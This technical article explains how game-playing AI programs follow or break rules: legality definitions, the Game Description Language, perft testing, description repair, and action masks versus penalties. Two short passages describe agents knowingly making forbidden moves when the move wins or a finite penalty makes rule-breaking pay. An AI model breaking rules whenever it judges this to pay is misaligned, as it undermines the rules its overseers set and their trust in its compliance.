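# Rule compliance in game-playing AI: rules given formally and rules learned from data

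## How a program gets the rules of a game, and how its compliance is measured

Rule compliance in game-playing AI is the degree to which a program's proposed moves follow the rules of the game. The subject hardly existed for decades because chess programs since the 1950s have contained a move generator, a routine that computes the permitted moves in a position. Even a weak program built this way cannot play an illegal move unless it has a bug. Two newer kinds of player lack that guarantee: neural networks trained on records of past games, and language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write their moves as text. Either can propose an illegal move, such as sliding a rook through a pawn. Games suit the study of such failures because an ordinary program can check every move exactly. Researchers also use them as evidence about whether AI systems reliably follow rules stated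 to them.

### What following the rules demands

Formally, a game consists of a set of states, a set A(s) of legal actions for each state s, a transition function that gives the next state after a player acts, and end conditions that determine which states are final and what the result is. A move is legal if it belongs to A(s), where s is the game's actual current state.

In a game of tic-tac-toe with the squares numbered 1 to 9 in reading order, X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 3, and X is to move. The set of legal moves is A(s) = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9}. Taking square 9 completes a diagonal and wins. Taking square 8 is legal but poor, because it passes up the win. Taking square 3 is illegal because O holds it. If X takes square 9, only that square changes, but the game is over, so O may not take square 6 even though it is empty. To follow the rules, a player must therefore know which squares are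 full, whose turn it is and whether the game has ended.

A program could in principle receive the whole game as a diagram of states and moves. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014) draws such a diagram for Nim, in which players take objects from heaps. Its example starts with heaps of one and two objects, so there are only six combinations of heap sizes. A diagram for chess would be impossibly large, so programs get the rules in a compressed or indirect form and have to work out A(s) from it.

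### Where legality comes from

The most explicit source of a game's rules is a formal description, written in a language that lets a program compute exactly what the rules imply. One example is the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language used since 2005 for programs that must play games they have not encountered before. Another is Ludii, a system for modelling board games. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) explains that evaluating the "playing rules" of a Ludii description at a given state returns the list of legal moves in that state. A simulator, meaning ordinary code that implements the game, serves the same purpose as a formal description.

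Rules written in prose leave more for the reader to infer than formal rules do. Rulebooks omit what readers are expected to know already, and even the *Laws of Chess* (2022), the official rules of the international chess federation (FIDE), state in their preface that they cannot cover every situation. Feedback on attempted moves is less explicit still, because the player learns only whether the game accepted each move.

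The last source is recorded games, which do not state the rules. The learner sees only legal moves, made by people or programs, and no examples of illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) explain in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a network trained to predict the next move in high-quality games cannot tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones, since strong players make neither. Training on games of random legal moves removes this bias toward good moves.

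The learner in such experiments is usually a transformer, a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, or here squares of a board) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A mechanism called attention lets it use all the earlier tokens to do this. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained transformers from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games written only as lists of squares, without showing them the board or the rules. They called the result a language model because the training method is the same, but "sequence network" is a less confusing name for a transformer that has seen only the recorded moves of one game. A language model proper is a general-purpose transformer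 trained on text of all kinds. Its training text probably included the rules of chess in prose and many game records, and it can also read new rules in its prompt.

Real systems often mix these sources. The language models in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) received a prose description of an unfamiliar game and then, at every turn, a list of legal moves from a simulator. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes chess networks that first inferred which moves were legal from game transcripts and were then trained further with a reward for legal moves. Many agents that learn by self-play use an action mask, which applies the true rules to remove illegal moves before the agent chooses. A low rate of illegal moves is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the player had to work out unaided.

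### The rules of chess and Othello that matter later

Most of the movement rules of chess are simple. A bishop moves along diagonals, a rook along ranks and files, and neither may pass over another piece. The rule that causes most trouble is that players may not make a move that leaves or places their own king in check, meaning under attack. A piece shielding its king from an enemy rook, bishop or queen is therefore pinned, and may not leave the line of attack. A move that follows the piece's movement rules but leaves the king in check is called pseudo-legal. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), the player was in check on 54% of the randomly arranged boards, but those positions accounted for 57 to 97% of the illegal moves on such boards, depending on the model.

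Two other rules depend on earlier moves. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook lands on the square the king has crossed. A player permanently loses the right to castle with a rook once the king or that rook has moved, and may not castle while a piece stands between them or while an enemy piece attacks the king's square, the square it crosses or the one it reaches. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, as though that pawn had advanced only one. The capture is allowed only on the very next move. The board alone does not show whether either move is available, so Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) records a position as a line of text that includes the side to move, the remaining castling rights and any square open to en passant capture.

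Standard algebraic notation (SAN) gives a chess move as the piece and its destination, as in Bb5, while the UCI notation used by chess software gives the starting and destination squares, as in f1b5.

Othello has fewer rules. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move loses the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sort violations into discs placed on occupied squares, discs that flip nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. One new disc can flip several lines at once, so a player who loses track of one early flip may misjudge squares all over the board.

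### What an illegal move can betray

A program may break a rule because it hasn't learned it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) comes close to isolating this case with a chess network of 64 million parameters that never had to predict a reply to check during training. In positions with the king in check, the network put 0.48 of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, the one it rated most probable matched the move played in 63.6% of positions, compared with 67.6% for a network with full training, so it lacked little besides the rule. Once the missing examples were restored, eight training steps cut the probability on moves that ignored the check from 0.48 to 0.14.

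A player may also know the rule but have the position wrong. State tracking means working out the current position from the moves so far. A program that receives a FEN line at each turn needs to do much less of it than one that sees only the moves.

A program must also apply a rule to every piece it concerns. To show that a rook move is legal, it has to inspect each square along the rook's path and then every enemy piece that might reach the king. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) reports that language models proposed diagonal moves in a game that allows only four directions, even though they had been given the full formal rules. The paper tentatively attributes this to the legality rule's reliance on adjacency, a condition defined elsewhere in the text.

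A model can make the right choice but lose credit for writing it in the wrong syntax. In the same experiments, a model had a fact right but wrote "score (blue, 5)" where the syntax required "(score blue 5)". *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) separately measures how often a chess answer is a well-formed move that could be legal on some board, how often it is legal on the board in question, and how often it is the best move.

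It is hard to tell from an illegal move why a network made it. Toshniwal and colleagues gave their networks 1,000 game openings of 51 to 100 moves, named the square of the piece to be moved, and sorted the illegal predictions by type. As the training set grew from 15,000 to 200,000 games, moves impossible for the type of piece on that square fell from 168 to 1. Moves through a blocking piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the king in check from 40 to 12. The first type of error points to poor state tracking. They note that a move through a blocking piece could mean either that the network has lost track of the blocker or that it never learned that a blocker makes the move illegal.

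An agent that can work out that a move is forbidden may still choose to make it, because the move wins or because nothing prevents it. In the game record, such a move looks the same as one made out of ignorance. One partial test is to ask the agent to list the legal moves in the same position. If it leaves out the move it has just played, it probably didn't play the move out of ignorance. Most studies of legality in games measure competence, so their error rates don't show how often agents knowingly break the rules.

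### The measures

The illegal-move rate is the share of an agent's proposed moves that the rules forbid. Legal probability mass is the total probability a network gives to legal moves at a position, whichever move it plays. In other tests, the agent must list all the legal moves or all the facts that hold in the next state. The exact-set score is the share of test cases in which the list contains every correct item and nothing else. The Jaccard index gives partial credit. It is the number of items that appear in both the agent's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. In live play, the program that prompts a language model and checks its moves, known as the harness, may also count retries after rejected moves and forfeits after too many rejections.

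These measures can give very different results for the same player. In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, the legal squares are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Suppose a network puts probability 0.70 on square 9, 0.10 on square 6, 0.10 on the occupied square 3, and 0.10 on text that names no square. Ten sampled answers fall in exactly those proportions. When asked for all the legal moves, the network lists 3, 4, 6 and 9.

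| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Illegal-move rate, out of all answers | 1/10 = 10% |
| Illegal-move rate, out of readable answers | 1/9 = 11% |
| Illegal-move rate, unreadable answers counted as illegal | 2/10 = 20% |
| Illegal-move rate if the network always plays its most probable move | 0% |
| Legal probability mass | 0.80 |
| Jaccard index of the list | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Exact-set score of the list | 0 |
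| Chance of needing a retry | 20% |
| Chance of a forfeit after three failed retries | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |

The forfeit figure assumes a fresh draw at each attempt. A model that stubbornly repeated its first answer would forfeit 20% of the time.

Measured compliance can depend heavily on how unparseable answers are counted. In *ChessArena* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model, playing without a list of legal moves, made illegal moves in 1.6% of its answers, and another 51.1% could not be parsed. Illegal moves therefore made up 3.3% of the parseable answers, and fewer than half of all answers were legal moves. Świechowski and colleagues instead give zero on both of their measures to any answer that cannot be parsed, or that contains illegal actions when the task is to generate actions. Scored this way, the list in the example would drop from 0.50 to 0.

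Partial-credit scores can also hide many errors. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for all the legal moves in chess positions, its average Jaccard index, which gives credit for partly correct lists, was 0.783, but its exact-set score was 0.150. A model whose first choice is usually legal can also rank illegal destinations above legal ones. Given the piece to move, the best-trained plain network of Toshniwal and colleagues named a legal destination 97.7% of the time. But when they took as many of its top predictions as there were legal destinations, only 85.6% of those predictions were legal.

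A model's average illegal-move rate depends on which positions are tested. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test in which language models read the rules of Ludo in prose, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finish. Cao and colleagues instead track the probability of an illegal move through the game. For OthelloGPT, a sequence network trained on 20 million random Othello games, this probability rises to 7.1% by move 58.

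Balogh and Jelasity set a far stricter standard. They call the combination of a network and its method of picking moves sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that has a legal continuation. Testing a sample of sequences can disprove soundness by turning up a single illegal move, but it can't prove soundness.

Retries and forfeits depend on the harness as much as on the player. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle Game Arena's chess matches, in which the model receives the FEN line and the moves so far but no list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly written move, the harness tells the model only that the move is invalid. The model has three retries at each turn, and a fourth failure loses the game. In the same platform's poker, a second illegal action in a row is converted to a check or a fold, and the game continues.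 The FIDE rules for human tournament players are stricter than the rules for the chess models. A first completed illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second by the same player normally loses the game.

### From the single move to the whole game

Small error rates add up over a game. Suppose each of a program's moves is illegal with probability e, whatever happened before. The first move is legal with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and a game in which the program makes n moves is clean with probability

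(1 − e)ⁿ.

The chance of a clean game, (1 − e)ⁿ, never exceeds exp(−en), because log(1 − e) is at most −e. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this bound for reasoning steps in general. With e = 1% and n = 40, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669, so about one game in three contains a violation. With e = 0.2% it is 0.923, so about one game in thirteen does. To keep 99 games in 100 clean, the program could make an illegal move only about once in 4,000 moves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at e = 1% the chance of a clean run drops below one half by the 69th step, but warns that the formula is only a baseline.

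Independence usually fails, partly because some stages of a game are harder than others. In the Game Arena matches with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came early in the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. Measuring only the first fifteen moves would greatly understate such a model's error rate over the whole game.

The risk of error also varies between games. If half of a program's games carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per move, the average is still 1%, but 72% of 40-move games are error-free, compared with 67% if every game carried a 1% risk. This mixture can also make the error rate seem to fall over time, even though it is constant within each game, because risky games drop out at their first error and the remaining games are increasingly the safe ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this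 objection to recent claims that AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

One error also makes another more likely. In the reasoning traces analysed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a state-tracking error followed 3.1% of correct steps and 8.9% of faulty ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones, though Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not. The chance of a clean game depends only on the error rate when no mistake has yet occurred. An average over all moves includes the higher error rate after a first mistake, so using it in the formula makes clean games look rarer than they are.

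*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of software operations rather than games, shows how far off the formula can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which predicts 35% success over chains of twenty, but its actual success rate was 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass without the model passing every intermediate check again. A chess match that allows retries and publishes only the result can similarly hide rule violations, since a model can win after proposing a dozen illegal moves.

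## Programs that compute legal moves from a formal description

### Games the program has never seen

A chess program's move generator contains only the rules of chess. Researchers in general game playing instead build programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and play it without human help. According to *General Board Game Concepts*, Jacques Pitrat described the first such system in 1968, for two-player games on rectangular boards with no hidden information. Barney Pell's Metagamer followed in 1992. It could play chess-like games and generate new ones, but its rule language could not express castling or en passant, as Kowalski, Mika and colleagues point out in *Regular Boardgames* (2017).

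The field took its modern form in 2005, when Stanford's Logic Group introduced GDL. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) announced an open competition with a $10,000 prize, which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held that summer. The competition ran annually until 2016. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010), entrants had to accept descriptions of unseen games at run time, and the time limits for some games were only 15 to 30 seconds. Players had to compute the legal moves from the description because they had no chance to learn them from thousands of practice games.

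### The Game Description Language

GDL represents a position as a set of facts and the rules of a game as logical rules that derive further facts. Its main keywords are these:

| Keyword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| role(P) | P is a player |
| init(F) | fact F holds at the start |
| true(F) | fact F holds now |
| legal(P, M) | player P may make move M now |
| does(P, M) | player P makes move M |
| next(F) | fact F will hold after the current moves |
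| terminal | the game is over |
| goal(P, N) | player P scores N points, from 0 to 100 |

The designer must define everything else from scratch, including the board, the pieces and even arithmetic, and also chooses the names. Świechowski and colleagues note that two descriptions with different symbols may represent the same game, so a program gets no help from a word such as "king".

To find the legal moves, a program adds the facts of the current state S to the description G, each wrapped in the keyword true. In the notation of He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*, player p may make move a if

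G ∪ Sᵗʳᵘᵉ ⊨ legal(p, a),

where ⊨ means that the left side logically implies the right. To find the next state, the program also adds a does fact for each player's move and collects every F for which it can derive next(F).

GDL relies on the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program cannot derive is false, so a description does not need to list illegal moves. The assumption also applies to the next state, so a piece disappears from the board unless a rule carries it over.

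A rule such as "p holds if p does not hold" has no consistent reading, so GDL descriptions must be stratified, meaning that no fact may depend on its own negation, even through a chain of other rules. A program can then sort the rules into layers and derive every fact in one layer before rules in a higher layer test whether a fact is absent. Any variable in a rule's conclusion or in a negated condition must also appear in a condition without negation. GDL takes most of this design from Datalog, a logic language for querying databases.

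If the facts it can build are bounded, a valid description expands into a finite list of rules without variables. These rules have exactly one intended model, which specifies every fact that holds. A program can apply the rules until no new facts appear, and can then answer any query about the position. Abdallah Saffidine proved in 2014 that GDL in general is Turing complete, so it can express any computation, including ones that never end. Practical systems use a bounded version.

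### Deriving the legal moves in tic-tac-toe

The following description covers all of tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered as in the earlier example. The sign ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Dots stand for more facts of the same kind. The description omits the keywords base and input, which list the possible facts and moves.

```
role(x).  role(o).  other(x,o).  other(o,x).
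square(1).  ...  square(9).
row(1,2,3).  row(4,5,6).  ...  row(1,5,9).  row(3,5,7).

init(control(x)).
init(empty(S)) :- square(S).

legal(P, mark(S)) :- true(control(P)), true(empty(S)).
legal(P, noop)    :- role(P), not true(control(P)).

next(holds(P,S)) :- does(P, mark(S)).
next(holds(P,S)) :- true(holds(P,S)).
next(empty(S))   :- true(empty(S)), not taken(S).
next(control(P)) :- true(control(Q)), other(Q,P).
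taken(S)         :- does(P, mark(S)).

line(P)  :- row(A,B,C), true(holds(P,A)),
            true(holds(P,B)), true(holds(P,C)).
open     :- true(empty(S)).
terminal :- line(P).
terminal :- not open.

goal(P,100) :- line(P).
goal(P,0)   :- other(P,Q), line(Q).
goal(P,50)  :- role(P), not line(x), not line(o).
```

The position from the previous section, with X to move, consists of ten facts: holds(x,1), holds(x,5), holds(o,2), holds(o,3), control(x), and empty(S) for S = 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

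1. It checks whether the game is over. Neither player holds three squares in a row, so it cannot derive line(x) or line(o). It derives open from empty(4), so "not open" fails. It cannot derive terminal, and play continues.
2. It applies the rule for mark. The condition true(control(P)) matches only control(x), so P must be x. The condition true(empty(S)) matches five facts, which give legal(x, mark(S)) for S = 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9.
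3. It applies the rule for noop, a move that does nothing. For x the negated condition fails, because control(x) is among the facts. For o it succeeds, because control(o) is absent, and the program derives legal(o, noop).
4. No other rule has legal in its conclusion, so the search is complete. Square 3 never appears, because the state does not contain empty(3).

X therefore has five legal moves, {4, 6, 7, 8, 9}. Suppose X marks 9. The program derives holds(x,9), carries over the four earlier marks, drops empty(9) and passes control to O. In the new state it can derive line(x) from row(1,5,9), so the game is over and X scores 100. It can still derive legal(o, mark(6)), because square 6 is empty and O has control. Under GDL's semantics, play ends at a terminal state, so O cannot make that move, and a program must test for the end of the game before it computes legal moves.

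A designer who wants to close the bottom right corner can add one condition to the rule for mark. The GDL keyword distinct requires two terms to differ:

```
legal(P, mark(S)) :- true(control(P)), true(empty(S)), distinct(S,9).
```

For the same position, the same program now derives the legal moves {4, 6, 7, 8}, which no longer include X's winning move. This requires no retraining or example games.

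The change also introduces a fault, because it can leave a player without a legal move before the game is over. Suppose X takes squares 1, 2, 6 and 7 while O takes 3, 4, 5 and 8. Neither has a line and it is X's turn, but X cannot take square 9, the only empty one. Because that square is empty, the program can still derive open, so the game does not end. To let it end in a draw, the designer must also add distinct(S,9) to the rule for open.

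### The guarantee and its conditions

A program that chooses only among the moves it has derived for its own role, and stops at terminal states, has an illegal-move rate of zero in games of any length. This holds for every valid description and every reachable position, provided that the interpreter derives exactly the description's consequences and the program starts from the init facts and updates the state with the moves the players actually make. Under these conditions the interpreter also finds all the legal moves, so its exact-set score is 1.

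The moves are guaranteed to be legal because the program derives them from the rules, so the guarantee does not extend to a language model that reads the same GDL text and predicts the legal moves. The guarantee also does not cover how good the moves are. Entrants in the competition usually chose among legal moves by simulating many games to the end, and some chose better than others.

### When the description or the interpreter is wrong

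A program can follow a game's formal description perfectly and still break the rules of the intended game if the description contains an error. Kowalski and Szykuła (2020), in *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, report that such errors occur in all general game-playing systems and sometimes go unnoticed for years. They found a subtle bug in every existing GDL version of Amazons, a board game common in experiments. Measuring the rate of illegal moves could not have exposed the bug, because a referee using the same faulty description would accept the players' wrong moves.

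Some GDL descriptions deliberately depart from the real game's rules. The GDL version of English checkers allows only one capture per turn, although the real game requires a piece to keep jumping while it can. Kowalski, Mika and colleagues explain that a full multiple capture is difficult to write in GDL and slow to compute, so people writing game descriptions simplify the rules. If a program inferred the rules from recorded play, the guarantee of legal moves likewise covers only the inferred rules.

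The interpreter may also have bugs. Chess programmers test their move generators with perft, short for "performance test", which counts every sequence of legal moves of a given length from a given position. If a generator's total differs from the correct one, it has a bug. From the starting position, the correct totals are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three, 197,281 of four and 4,865,609 of five, counting each player's move separately.

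A perft test can reveal a missing rule only if it runs deep enough for that rule to apply. From the starting position, a generator that lacks en passant gives the right totals up to length four and fails at five. White needs two moves to bring a pawn to the fifth rank, Black must then advance a pawn two squares to land beside it, and White can capture only on White's third move. Castling cannot occur before the seventh move of a sequence, because White must first move a pawn, the bishop and the knight to clear the squares between king and rook. Programmers therefore also run perft from positions where the special moves are already available. A matching total does not prove that the generator is correct, since one missing move and one extra move can cancel out.

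Kowalski and Szykuła recommend perft for general game descriptions too, along with random playouts, which are games played to the end with random legal moves. If two descriptions of the same game give different average scores or game lengths over many playouts, at least one of them probably has an error. These tests compare one implementation with another, so they miss any mistake that both implementations share.

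### Repairing a faulty description

A designer can also check that a description is well-formed, the standard requirement for a sensible game. In a well-formed game, every player has a legal move until the game ends, every line of play ends, and each player can win through some sequence of moves by all the players. The tic-tac-toe variant with the closed corner fails because X can be left without a legal move. Theorem provers could already detect such faults, but He and colleagues present the first automated method for correcting them.

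He and colleagues define a repair as a set of edits to the rules for `legal` and `next`. An edit may delete a rule, change its conclusion, add or remove a condition, or create a new rule, up to a fixed limit on new rules. Edits may not change the starting position, the scoring or the conditions for ending the game, since He and colleagues regard such changes as designing a new game. Each edit has a positive whole-number weight. The minimal repair problem is to find the set of edits with the lowest total weight that gives the game the properties the designer wants and none of those the designer rules out.

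The designer writes the properties in Game Temporal Logic, which can describe a fixed number of successive states. Wanted properties must hold in every line of play, while unwanted ones must fail in at least one. For example, to require that X can win, the designer lists "X never wins" as unwanted, and a single line of play in which X wins meets this requirement.

This difference determines how hard the problem is. A repair exists within a given cost if some set of edits within that cost gives every line of play the wanted properties. He and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a repair exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of "there exists, such that for all" problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Without any wanted properties, the "for all" part disappears and the problem becomes NP-complete. Deciding whether some minimum-cost repair contains a particular edit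 is Δ₃ᴾ-complete, or Δ₂ᴾ-complete without wanted properties. Finding a minimum-cost repair is complete for the corresponding classes of search problems, FΔ₃ᴾ and FΔ₂ᴾ.

In a case study, He and colleagues took a correct GDL description of tic-tac-toe and removed the rule that returns the turn to X after O has moved. They then asked a solver for the minimum-cost repair that would make the game well-formed within nine moves. The solver added one unconditional fact, next(control(x)), at a cost of 1. The repaired game is well-formed, but X now has control on every turn, so both players move at once from the second turn on.

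He and colleagues next required that X should not always have control. The minimum-cost repairs now had a cost of 2. They included the missing rule, but also a rule that gives X the next turn unless X has just marked the corner (1,1). Every minimum-cost repair produced ordinary tic-tac-toe only after He and colleagues also required that exactly one player have control at each step. On a laptop, the solver took 35 seconds to find a minimum-cost repair for the first request and 122 seconds for the last. He and colleagues name scalability as a possible limitation, and tic-tac-toe is one of the smallest familiar games. The successive requests also show that a repair may not restore the intended game if the designer's list of properties is incomplete.

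### Ludii and Regular Boardgames

GDL lost popularity partly because inference in it is slow and its descriptions are long. The two best-known alternatives, Ludii and Regular Boardgames (RBG), take opposite approaches. Ludii has a large vocabulary of ready-made game concepts, called ludemes. Its rule for placing a mark in tic-tac-toe is "(play (to Mover (empty)))". RBG has a small set of elementary actions, such as stepping to a neighbouring square, checking which piece stands there or replacing it. A regular expression, a compact pattern for sequences of symbols, specifies which sequences of actions form a legal move. To forbid moves that leave the king in check, the RBG description of chess ends each move with a test that no sequence of enemy actions can capture the king.

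*Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the description of chess takes 4,392 tokens in GDL, 641 in RBG and 548 in Ludii, and that tic-tac-toe takes 381, 101 and 24. Shorter descriptions are easier to check by eye, but they rely on more hidden code. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ludii's backgammon sometimes ends a move too early, and that a player with only three pieces left in Ludii's Mill Game cannot capture by forming a mill.

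The languages also differ in which games they can express. GDL covers finite games without chance or hidden information, including games with simultaneous moves. GDL-II, which Thielscher introduced in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* in 2010, adds chance and hidden information. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (2026) still uses a fragment of GDL-II. Ludii also handles chance and hidden information, while RBG covers only turn-based games without either.

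A proof that a language can express every game in some class is little evidence that the language is convenient to use. The proofs for RBG and Ludii encode the entire game tree, which would be impossibly large for chess. In practice, go and international checkers have workable descriptions in RBG, but Kowalski, Mika and colleagues reported that nobody had encoded either game in GDL.

The relative speed of Ludii and RBG is disputed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (2019), by Ludii's developers, reported 720 random chess playouts per second for Ludii and 714 for RBG. Kowalski and Szykuła, who helped to develop RBG, could not obtain the Ludii version used in that experiment, so they examined a later release. They found that only 5 of the 14 games had fully equivalent rules in the two systems. They wrote more closely matching versions where they could, then measured the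 speed of Ludii, RBG and GDL again. For GDL they used a propositional network, or propnet, which turns the game description into a logic circuit and is the fastest known general method for GDL.

| Random playouts per second | GDL (propnet) | RBG | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 104,500 | 526,930 | 422,836 |
| Connect Four | 45,894 | 190,171 | 63,427 |
| Breakthrough | 2,735 | 19,916 | 3,546 |
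| Reversi | 373 | 8,682 | 1,312 |
| Chess | 45 | 523 | 14 |

Ludii's chess rules still differed from the others in this test. Its developers later corrected their own comparison, and Piette and colleagues also give 14 chess playouts per second for Ludii, against 704 for RBG. Ludii was faster in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, where Kowalski and Szykuła measured 26,878 playouts per second against RBG's 2,430.

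The method of inference can matter as much to speed as the language. In the experiments of Kowalski, Mika and colleagues, a traditional logic interpreter for GDL examined 120 chess positions per second during random play, a propnet 14,467 and compiled RBG 148,248. Propnets can run out of memory on large games. Another way to speed up inference is to compile the description into ordinary program code, and *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* reports gains of 28% to 7,300% over a logic interpreter. In *Efficient Reasoning in Regular Boardgames*, Kowalski, Miernik and colleagues (2020) found that the best RBG code could compete with some systems that used handwritten code for each game.

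Regular Games, a successor to RBG that also covers chance and hidden information, is the fastest system in recent tests. It represents the rules as a graph whose paths correspond to moves. Miernik and colleagues measured 1,572 chess playouts per second for Regular Games, 995 for RBG and 113 for Ludii, on newer hardware than the earlier tests used. Regular Games is typically 10 to 20 times as fast as Ludii.

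Every general game description language can express games whose legal moves are hard to compute. Deciding whether a player has any legal move is EXPTIME-complete in bounded GDL, PSPACE-complete in RBG and EXPSPACE-complete in Regular Games. In the worst case, known algorithms take time that grows at least exponentially with the length of the description. For most popular board games, computing legal moves is far easier.

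### Perfect compliance without understanding

A Game Description Language (GDL) player has a perfect record of legal play because it computes its legal moves from the formal rules. More games can reveal bugs but cannot strengthen this guarantee. The record is also not evidence that the program understands the rules in any wider sense, because the interpreter would apply a nonsensical rule as exactly as a sensible one. The tic-tac-toe repair with simultaneous turns illustrates this.

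The method also works outside games wherever someone can state both the rules and the situation formally. The main risk of error there is in translating them into formal terms. FIDE admits that its laws cannot cover every situation, which suggests that this translation may require considerable judgement even for chess. Experiments on players that learn the rules also depend on the method, because they usually check the players' moves against a move generator's list. If the generator omits a legal move and a player makes it, the experimenter will wrongly record a violation.

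## Agents trained by self-play: legal-move masks, penalties and learned models

A move generator can also filter the output of a neural network, and many of the strongest game-playing agents of the past decade work this way. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy of itself. The network learns to pick good moves, and ordinary code usually determines which moves are legal.

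### How an action mask works

The network has one output for every action that could ever occur in the game, and it gives each action a a score l(a). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(l(a)) by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. An action mask restricts that sum to the legal set A(s):

π(a | s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)), summed over b in A(s), if a is in A(s), and 0 otherwise.

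In practice, programmers replace the score of every illegal action with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax.

Suppose a game has four moves, and only b and d are legal in the current position. The agent plays b and receives a reward of 1. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, then changes each move's score in proportion to the reward multiplied by that score's effect on the log-probability of b. The last two columns give the direction and relative size of each change.

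| Move | Score | Probability, no mask | Probability, mask | Change, no mask | Change, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (illegal) | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| b (legal) | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.70 | +0.25 |
| c (illegal) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| d (legal) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The mask raises the legal probability mass from 0.40 to 1 and keeps the ratio between b and d at three to one. The illegal moves receive no gradient because the mask has overwritten their scores with a constant. If the network had scored move a at 5 instead of 1.39, the final probabilities would be the same. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the resulting gradient is still a correct policy gradient for the masked agent. The mask is differentiable in any given position because it either leaves a score alone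 or replaces it with a constant.

The scores of illegal moves can still drift, because the network uses the same weights for every position, so training on one position affects the others. But this kind of training does not push the network towards low scores for these moves.

### Penalties instead of masks

The main alternative is to let the agent attempt illegal actions and reduce its reward when it does. *VAM* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on chess, calls a finite penalty of this kind a soft constraint. In its formal setting, a forbidden action earns a fixed negative reward and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy gives forbidden actions zero probability, as a mask does. With a finite penalty, the best policy can include breaking the rule. For example, if a loss gives a reward of -1 and an illegal move gives -0.5, a player facing certain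 defeat gets a higher reward by moving illegally.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources and return them to its base, in games of at most 200 steps. Each command had eight parts, including the unit to act, the type of action and the target of any attack. A map of height h and width w had 9,216(hw)² possible commands, nearly all of them invalid. Usually only two units were available, so a random choice of unit was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% of the time on the largest.

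They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and averaged the results over four runs. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid command. The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the masked agents could still issue some invalid commands. The table gives the average reward per game at the end of training, with the best of the four penalties for each map.

| Map | Possible commands | Mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
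|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2.4 million | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 92 million | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 604 million | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 3.1 billion | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the agents without a mask took between 1.57% and 3.43%, and never learned the task. Most of the penalised agents on the larger maps learned to avoid the penalty and almost stopped choosing invalid units, but they did not learn to harvest.

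Huang and Ontañón also tested a "naive" version that samples moves with the mask but computes the gradient without it. It did well on the small maps but needed 49% of the training time to solve the largest, compared with 18% for the proper version, which uses the mask for both steps. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) later found the proper version clearly better in the full game.

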